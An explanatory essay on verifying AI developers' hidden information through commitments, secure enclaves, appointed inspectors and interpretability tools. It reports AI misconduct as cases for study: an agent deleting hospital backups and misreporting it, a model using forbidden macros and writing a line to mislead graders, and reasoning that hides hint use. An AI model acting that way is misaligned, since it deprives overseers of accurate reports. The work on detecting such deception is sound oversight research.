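Google's paper did attract people to the problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to improve a circuit for adding points. By 26 July the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's, but a version adapted to the full attack needed only 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, also co-wrote the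 contest paper. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites later designs for the full attack that use 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits and 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates, less than half of Google's lower gate count.

Most of what an AI developer wants to hide from an auditor would be harder to rediscover than Google's circuits. Schrottenloher could rebuild the circuits because they follow from arithmetic and published techniques, but nobody can deduce a randomly chosen key or what the hospital's agent wrote on 3 March. Weights can't be reconstructed this way either, because they depend on the developer's data and an expensive training run. A new training method is more like Google's circuits, because if a developer proves that its method achieves a certain result, competitors learn that the result is possible and may soon find their own way to achieve it.

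### The December 2026 announcement

In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to disclose such findings in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI did not do so when they reported weaknesses in cryptography that December.

By late November, people on social media were claiming that AI companies had broken widely used encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, one of which describes a new quantum attack on the standards meant to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers could read it and judge that it posed no practical threat. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

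Other findings also went unpublished. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

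The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

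Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The statement contains no proof, hash or other commitment.

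| | Google, March 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected cryptography | Named, down to the curve | Not named |
| Cost of an attack | Stated, with a proof for the main step | Not stated |
| Commitment to the hidden work | Published hash of each circuit | None in the statement |
| Confirmation | Anyone can check the proof | US and British agencies, without technical details |
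| Independent reproduction | Schrottenloher, after two months | Outsiders do not know what to reproduce |

The British confirmation makes the companies' account somewhat more credible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the agency repeated the work or relied on its US partner.

The companies could have published a hash of their findings with almost no effort, as Anthropic already does for undisclosed software flaws. They could later have shown that they had the document by 5 December, but not that it was correct.

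A proof like Google's would have been harder to provide in December, when even the algorithm's name was a secret. Google could safely name the curve because cryptographers had known for decades that quantum computers threatened it. In principle, a company could prove that it can break at least one algorithm on a list without revealing which, but it would need a way to test the attack inside the proof. Google could do this because an ordinary computer can simulate its circuits. There may be no such test for a mathematical weakness if the attack is still too slow to run.

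Withholding the name does not avoid all the risks Gidney described. Other researchers now know there is something to find, and spies know which two companies have it.

Independent experts could examine such findings in confidence. In late November, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the Cryptography Incident Review Group had been formed to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. Its 21 members include Matthew Green and Dan Boneh, a co-author of Google's paper. If they examined the December findings and published their opinion, outsiders would still have to take someone's word, but it would be the word of named specialists outside both companies.

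## Secure hardware and appointed inspectors

Sometimes an auditor wants an answer that no existing zero-knowledge system can produce, or that nobody can express as a calculation. The developer can then let a program on a secure chip or a human inspector use the secret and report the result, provided both sides accept the arrangement. The auditor never receives the key or the weights, but has to trust the chip or the inspector.

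### Opening one record on a secure chip

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner and other software on the machine should be unable to interfere with the program or read its data. The chip also contains a signing key that nobody should be able to extract.

The developer in the hospital case could use such a chip to open the record of 3 March:

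1. The developer and the auditor agree on the source code of a short program that decrypts one record. Each compiles it and computes a hash of the result, called the measurement, *M*.
2. The program starts in an enclave. The chip computes *M* from what it has loaded, and the program generates a new pair of keys.
3. The auditor sends a random number *n*. The chip signs *M*, the program's public key and *n* together. This is the attestation.
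4. The developer and the auditor each check the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare *M* with their own value. The random number rules out an old attestation.
5. The developer encrypts its log key under the program's public key, so that only the program in the enclave can read it.
6. The auditor sends in the hospital's copy of the ciphertext. The program decrypts it and signs the plaintext together with a hash of the ciphertext.
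7. The program ends, and the log key disappears with the enclave's memory.

The auditor leaves with the two pages and a signature that a judge can also check. But the program decrypts with whatever key the developer gives it, so to rule out the two-key trick, the program should first check that key against a commitment the developer published before March.

The developer has to read the source code carefully too. Two pages of text contain about a thousand spaces, and a malicious program could leak a 256-bit key by doubling some of them.

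A program in an enclave could also search the developer's whole log for 3 March and release only the records that mention backups. A zero-knowledge proof would have to cover every step of that search, while the enclave only has to run it. If the developer published the root of its log at the time, the program can check that it has received every entry.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to test a whole model without showing the auditor the developer's weights or the developer the auditor's test questions. The auditor shows the questions only to a regulator, because the developer could otherwise train the model to answer them. Both sides check the enclave's attestation before sending in their material encrypted. The program runs the test and releases one overall score. The chip signs the score together with hashes of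 the model, the test code and the questions, and the signed result goes into a public log.

Customers then use the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. If the hospital's agent had run this way, and the signed replies had included the hidden reasoning, the developer could show that this model wrote the two pages, which it can't do with an enclave it sets up in June.

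The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It used four CPU cores and no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues stored the weights in 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU without enclave, 16-bit model |
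|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave did not lower the scores. Outside the enclave, the same 4-bit model answered between 48.6% and 52.6% of the knowledge questions correctly. But the audit certifies this compressed model, and customers may be using the full one. An enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, which does not mean that the two behave alike.

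The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and using the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 such GPUs could not be combined within one enclave, which ruled out the largest models.

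### A grant application as a test case

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same idea to grant review. A public agency that scores proposals with an AI model may want to keep the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant may want to know whether the agency scored the proposal as submitted, using the model it had approved.

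In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes of the approved model, guide and instructions. For each proposal, an enclave then produces a signed bundle. It contains a hash of the original file, a hash of the text the model received, the measurement, the evaluation, and a timestamp from an outside service. An appeal board can check the bundle without seeing the guide.

The two hashes differ because the agency removes hidden text, which an applicant could use to tell the model to give top marks. The agency does this cleaning outside the enclave, so the board has to repeat it to be sure that nothing else was removed. An auditor in the hospital case would face the same problem if the developer removed patients' names before sending a record into the enclave.

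Bicakci stresses that the bundle does not show that an evaluation was fair or scientifically sound. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of speed or cost. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud already runs a language model in an enclave under a published policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and instructions, and Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference. These systems mainly protect prompts and weights from the people who run the machines, but an auditor could use the same kind of attestation.

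### Who has the machine

An auditor who accepts an attestation trusts the chip maker, which could sign a false one. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. The developer then has to send its weights to every chip, and a flaw in any chip could leak the weights.

The auditor also has to trust the program, as the users of Google's first proof about quantum circuits did. Somebody must decide which measurements to approve. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency under scrutiny keeps the list of approved measurements, and recommends giving it to an independent body.

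When the machine's owner is the suspect, the greatest weakness is physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server with current Intel or AMD chips extract secret keys from an enclave. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with a nonsensical measurement, and it passed verification at the highest level of trust. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the same processors. Earlier attacks of this type had worked only on machines with older memory.

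Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this kind remain outside what its products protect against. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it had no plans to provide mitigations. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre, but it is little help to an auditor whose only evidence comes from a machine on the developer's premises. A developer that had extracted the chip's signing key could write two pages in June and sign them as the output of the agreed program.

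If the auditor keeps the machine instead, the developer can no longer forge attestations with it, but the auditor could extract the log key or the weights. A host that sided with neither would protect both. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon supplied and housed the secure hardware. An auditor of Anthropic might object to that arrangement because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

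Later attacks can also cast doubt on old results, since someone who obtains a chip's key next year could sign a statement and backdate it to this year. The auditor should therefore get each signed result timestamped by an outside service as soon as it is produced.

### Inspection under a court order

Courts had a procedure for letting outsiders examine trade secrets long before secure chips existed. In American patent cases, one side's experts often need to read the other side's source code, and the federal court for Northern California has a model order for this. The code's owner puts it on a secured computer that has no connection to the internet or other machines, in a locked-down room. The experts can read and search the code but cannot copy it, and the owner may watch to make sure they don't. They can request paper copies of limited portions needed for court filings. The owner learns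 the experts' names beforehand and can object to them, and the other side keeps a record of everyone who has seen the code.

An expert can explain to a judge under oath what the code does, which a signature can't, and the other side can cross-examine the expert. But the expert sees the code that the owner has loaded onto the computer. To determine whether the same code was running on 3 March, the expert needs other evidence, such as a hash that the hospital received at the time.

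Inspectors also depend on the host's equipment. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the publishers' experts searched the company's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' work from one of them. The company recovered much of it, but without the original folders and file names, and the publishers said they could not use the recovered data to trace where their articles had gone. The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested.

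### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Where no court or law requires an inspection, the developer sets the terms, which differed between two METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but made no redactions.

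Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for evaluators. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see that information and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

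The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included training metrics, the computing power spent on each type of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

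Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

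METR published a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders can test the released models and compare the scores, but the conclusion depends heavily on models they cannot run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a reader with only the public models could still argue for a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, an argument that the internal models make hard to maintain.

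*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Readers therefore rely on METR's account of evidence from Anthropic's records, and the assessment acknowledges that they have to depend on METR's judgement more than they ideally would. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

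METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second document from the same day, shows more clearly what METR's word can add. The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the private estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

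Checking the public report's authenticity could not have revealed this, because the report was genuine and 1.97 is less than two. It took somebody who had read both versions to notice that the wording gave the wrong impression.

### What a proof could have added

Some of METR's findings rest on arithmetic that Anthropic could have proved. For example, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic had published a cryptographic commitment to its total training computation every month, it could now prove in zero knowledge that the total grew no faster after October 2025 than before, without revealing the totals. The calculation is tiny compared with running a language model. The proof would not show that Anthropic had counted all of its chips, so an inspector would still have to investigate that.

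Anthropic could also publish a hash of each document that METR relied on. The redactions would stay in place, but a court or legislature that later obtained the documents could confirm that they were the ones METR had seen. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

Other findings have no such proof. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to piece it together. The 80% figure is a judgement of that kind. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra added that AI companies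 rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. A zero-knowledge proof needs such a claim, while an inspector can start with a vague question and find out what the company should have claimed.

Inspectors can also leak what they learn, on purpose or by accident. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. A developer that lets several organisations read its most valuable secrets has to worry about the security of each.

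### The three methods compared

The table sets both methods beside zero-knowledge proofs. The cost figures come from different tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure chip | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust needed | The cryptography, the software and the exact statement | The chip maker, the program and whoever has the machine | The inspector, and the records the developer supplies |
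| Cost | Milliseconds for a public-key decryption; 41 to 94 times ordinary inference for a model's output | 2.2 times the same run outside the enclave for Schnabl and colleagues, or 48 times a GPU run | Two and a half people for eleven weeks in METR's case |
| What can leak | Only the statement, if the system is fully zero-knowledge | The agreed result, or everything inside if someone breaks the chip | Whatever the inspector repeats, copies or loses to hackers |
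| Correct opening | Yes | Yes, if the program checks the key against an earlier commitment | Yes, if the inspector controls the decryption software |
| Origin | Only with commitments from the time | Yes, if the model ran in an enclave at the time | Partly, from interviews and other systems' logs |
| Completeness | Only within a log the developer committed to | The same, unless every action had to pass through the chip | Partly, by looking for records that nobody mentioned |
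| Meaning | No | No | An informed opinion |

An inspector can also ask the developer to open a record with a proof that anyone can check. Suppose an inspector finds, in the developer's logs for 3 March, the record of the second copy of the model, which recognised the backups. The inspector's notes would be weak evidence in court, and the developer could dispute them, so the inspector can ask for a proof of that record before leaving. If the developer refuses, the hospital's lawyers at least know which record to ask the judge for.

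## Internal states: why activations are not a ciphertext with one plaintext

Suppose that after the deletion, the hospital's agent reported removing only temporary files. If the model had recognised the backups, that report was a lie. The developer can recompute the model's activations from the weights and the input, and could prove the result of any agreed calculation on them. Such a calculation resembles decryption because it turns unreadable numbers into a readable answer.

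In ElGamal, the public key and ciphertext determine a single plaintext, and everyone agrees on the arithmetic that recovers it. No comparable rule determines what several thousand activations mean in words. Researchers have built tools to interpret activations, but two careful attempts to build the same tool can produce different interpretations of the same activations.

### Classifiers

To build a probe, which is a classifier that scores activations, researchers collect activations from cases where they know the correct label, such as honest and dishonest replies. A program then finds the calculation that best separates the two groups.

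Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained classifiers on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contained something it knew to be false. They then tested the classifiers on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so its denials were lies, while the other model's identical denials were true. Nobody could have told them apart by reading the transcripts, but a classifier did so with an AUROC of 99.5%, meaning a random lie had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a random honest reply (guessing would give 50%). At the chosen threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

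A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most of what it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 97.9% for a classifier that detects falsification by AI agents. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns, the classifier caught 56.8% of the sessions with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A 2% rate means about two false alarms in a session with a hundred harmless turns.

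Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if its input clearly supports the statement, if the model asserts it when it has no incentive to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. If the agent had read a folder listing headed "backups", it would meet the first condition. But the auditor wants to know whether the agent took in that heading, which the definition assumes.

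The choice of training examples can reverse a reading. If a model answers truthfully in every example, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are always the same, so a classifier may learn to detect either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), classifiers trained only on examples without deception had an AUROC near zero when tested on a model that answered falsely, meaning they were almost always wrong. Classifiers trained on a mix of honest and deceptive examples reached 100% on the same layer. A developer could prove either score, because each is a correct calculation on the activations.

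### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder represents the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed list of numbers. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "hospital records".

The same activations can be written as a sum of features in more than one way. For example, (4, 5) equals 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1), but also 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1). Both sums are exact and use two features. Training narrows the choice by looking for a dictionary that needs few features across a very large number of texts, but doesn't reduce it to one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the training with only the random starting point changed. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for the open model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their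 features.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, dictionaries with partly random features were almost as easy to interpret (scoring 0.87) as fully trained ones (0.90).

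Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. An auditor could therefore accept only features found in several independent runs, and the developer could prove that one of them was active when the agent wrote its report. But this would not prove that the label "backup files" is accurate, because the label is somebody's summary of the texts that activate the feature.

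### Descriptions in plain English

A more recent method produces whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together at Anthropic. One copy describes activations in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

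Anthropic uses these descriptions to audit models before release. In one case, the company told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a program. The model used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. According to the descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model wrote nothing about this in its output.

Rebuilding activations from a description resembles checking an RSA decryption by encrypting the claimed plaintext again, but with a sound RSA key only one plaintext gives a match. Descriptions match only approximately, typically accounting for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and false ones can do about as well as true ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two systems for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one that began training with sensible descriptions and one that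 began with deliberately false ones. The first ended up accounting for 70% of the variation and the second for 68%, but only 7.6% of the first system's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible.

Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details are. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believed that way because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, a model's true belief is unobservable.

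*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no measure of how well the activations can be rebuilt is enough to certify what a description means. Suppose the first copy always writes "backup" for temporary files and "temporary file" for backups, and the second copy reverses the swap. The rebuilt activations are as close as before, but the description the auditor reads is false.

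In Denamganaï's experiments, the descriptions were usually enough to identify the right conversation but rarely enough to tell a true account of it from a similar false one. A language model that ranked such accounts using only the descriptions scored 12% of the way from chance to a perfect ranking for one model and about 25% for another. When it read the conversations instead, it scored 92% to 100% of the way. Šekrst and Geld (2026) likewise argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

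The descriptions still have some use. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. A developer could prove that the describing model produced a certain sentence from the agent's activations, since that is an ordinary model output, but this would not show whether the sentence is true.

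### Many explanations of one small network

Better tools may remove many of these errors, but there may be no single right explanation for a tool to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and output 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs was 1.

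A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole job on its own. On average, they could interpret the units in each part as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways. This gave more than 45,000 explanations that all fitted the network's behaviour perfectly, though most were incompatible with one another. They also took two candidate procedures and changed the network's activations to test whether its units behaved like the steps of each. Both procedures passed with perfect scores, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the units.

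The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, so the problem might be smaller in language models, although the decline levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale must show why.

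The hospital's auditor faces a similar choice. The agent may have thought the files were temporary, or it may have recognised them as old backups and assumed that its instructions to tidy up covered them. Both explanations fit the deletion, but the agent's report was honest only if the first is right.

### How this differs from deniable encryption

Deniable encryption also lets a dishonest party pick a convenient version and pass the check. But a deniable ciphertext has a true plaintext that the sender knows. The ambiguity is designed into the encryption scheme, and a developer can avoid it by choosing a different one. Activations are ambiguous without anyone having designed them to be. Even an honest developer faces this ambiguity, may not know which reading is right, and has no other kind of model to switch to.

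An auditor can use experiments to rule out some readings of activations, because activations affect what the model does next. No experiment on a one-time pad ciphertext can narrow down the possible plaintexts. The ambiguity that remains in activations also matters less for some questions than for others. All of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their small network agree on what it outputs, so an auditor who only wants to predict a model's behaviour might accept any of them, but one who wants to know whether the agent lied cannot.

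### Ruling out readings

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers can test a reading of a model's activations by changing them. To find out whether part of the model is necessary for a behaviour, they remove it and see whether the behaviour disappears. To find out whether it is sufficient, they copy its activations from one run into another and see whether the behaviour appears there.

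Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about somebody who grabbed a carrot. The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half the attempts the rhyme changed, usually to end in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme ahead, as the description suggested.

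In the hospital case, the developer could alter the activations that supposedly mean "temporary file" and see whether the agent still deletes the folder. The altered run is also a calculation, so in principle the developer could prove its result.

Interventions can mislead too. If researchers allow a complicated enough rule for matching a network's activations to a procedure, almost any procedure will seem to fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports more than 80% agreement under intervention for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The auditor's question is also about what would have happened in one particular case, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers often describe an intervention's general effect as if it showed this.

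Another test of a reading is whether it helps predict what the model will do in new cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and traced its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another AI to predict the effect of such edits. It predicted no better with sparse features, English descriptions or a model that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone.

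Readings have matched other predictions better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote eleven sets of test questions to look more like real use. They expected the descriptions to mention a test less often, and such mentions fell or stayed equally frequent in every set.

The hospital may learn more from rerunning the session than from reading the activations. The developer could run the agent thirty times on the original input and thirty times with the folder clearly marked as the only backups, and prove the results. If the agent deleted the folder just as often with the clear label, the developer could hardly blame the deletion on a misunderstanding about the files. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation of this kind at $1 to $2, not counting any proofs.

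### Reasoning text has one plaintext but may leave things out

With undeniable encryption, the developer can prove that the two pages of reasoning are the only plaintext. But those pages may omit what led to the deletion.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that reasoning text can omit such causes. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that they added wording to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases.

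Later figures are higher but depend on the judging method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another. In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 95.5% of its reasoning texts and 72.5% of the answers that users see, and several other models almost never acknowledged them in their answers. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the hidden reasoning, even though it may be incomplete.

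Reasoning can also look careful while omitting the decisive step. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested three older models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning typically covered the document's structure and left out the departure.

These tests may make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent planning a long clean-up of the hospital's storage probably needs its notes. But deleting one folder takes little reasoning, so the model could have decided to do it without writing down why.

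### Questions that nobody can state in advance

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement to prove, and auditors often begin without one. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues say they start their audits with only vague hypotheses about why a model acted as it did.

One of their audits examined why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation that the model answered in Russian, the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The team suspected faulty training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They find it hard to imagine a question they could have asked beforehand that would have led them to the same observation.

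UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Proofs are best suited to monitoring, because a monitor can run the same check on every session, whereas an audit or investigation usually begins with a search.

An auditor who searches through enough explanations will find one that fits by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that this risk grows with the number of possible explanations. To reduce this risk, an auditor could use an inspector or a secure chip to search for a hypothesis, state it exactly, and then ask for a proof on sessions not used in the search.

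### Why weights are more than a key

A key is a random number, and another would have worked just as well. Once the developer has proved that it used the right key, nobody needs to see it. But the weights determine how the agent behaves, and they may be what the auditor is investigating.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about activations. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was in neither the prompts nor the replies, so a complete set of logs would not have contained it, even if every entry were proven authentic. The activation-reading model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

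Neither a commitment to the weights nor a proof of the model's output shows the auditor what the model has learned. The hospital's agent may have learned in training to treat old files as rubbish, or to report that it deleted only temporary files regardless of what it deleted. Tests on new cases could reveal such a habit, unless it is rare.

### Agreeing on the reading beforehand

As with public-key decryption, the developer and the auditor can still both know the rule before the dispute. In June, "the model did not know that these were backups" is too vague to prove. But suppose that in January they had agreed on a classifier for lies, the layers and words it would read, and the threshold for an alarm. The developer could then prove the much narrower but well-defined claim that the agent's report scored below the threshold.

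The value of a low score depends on the classifier's error rates. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent lied. If the classifier catches 94% of lies and flags 3% of honest statements, as in the test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a low score reduces that chance to about 6%. If it catches only 18.9% of lies, as the classifier in *AgentDecept* did at its stricter setting, the chance is still at least 45%. Both sets of figures come from artificial tests, so the two sides would need to measure the error rates again on work like the hospital's.

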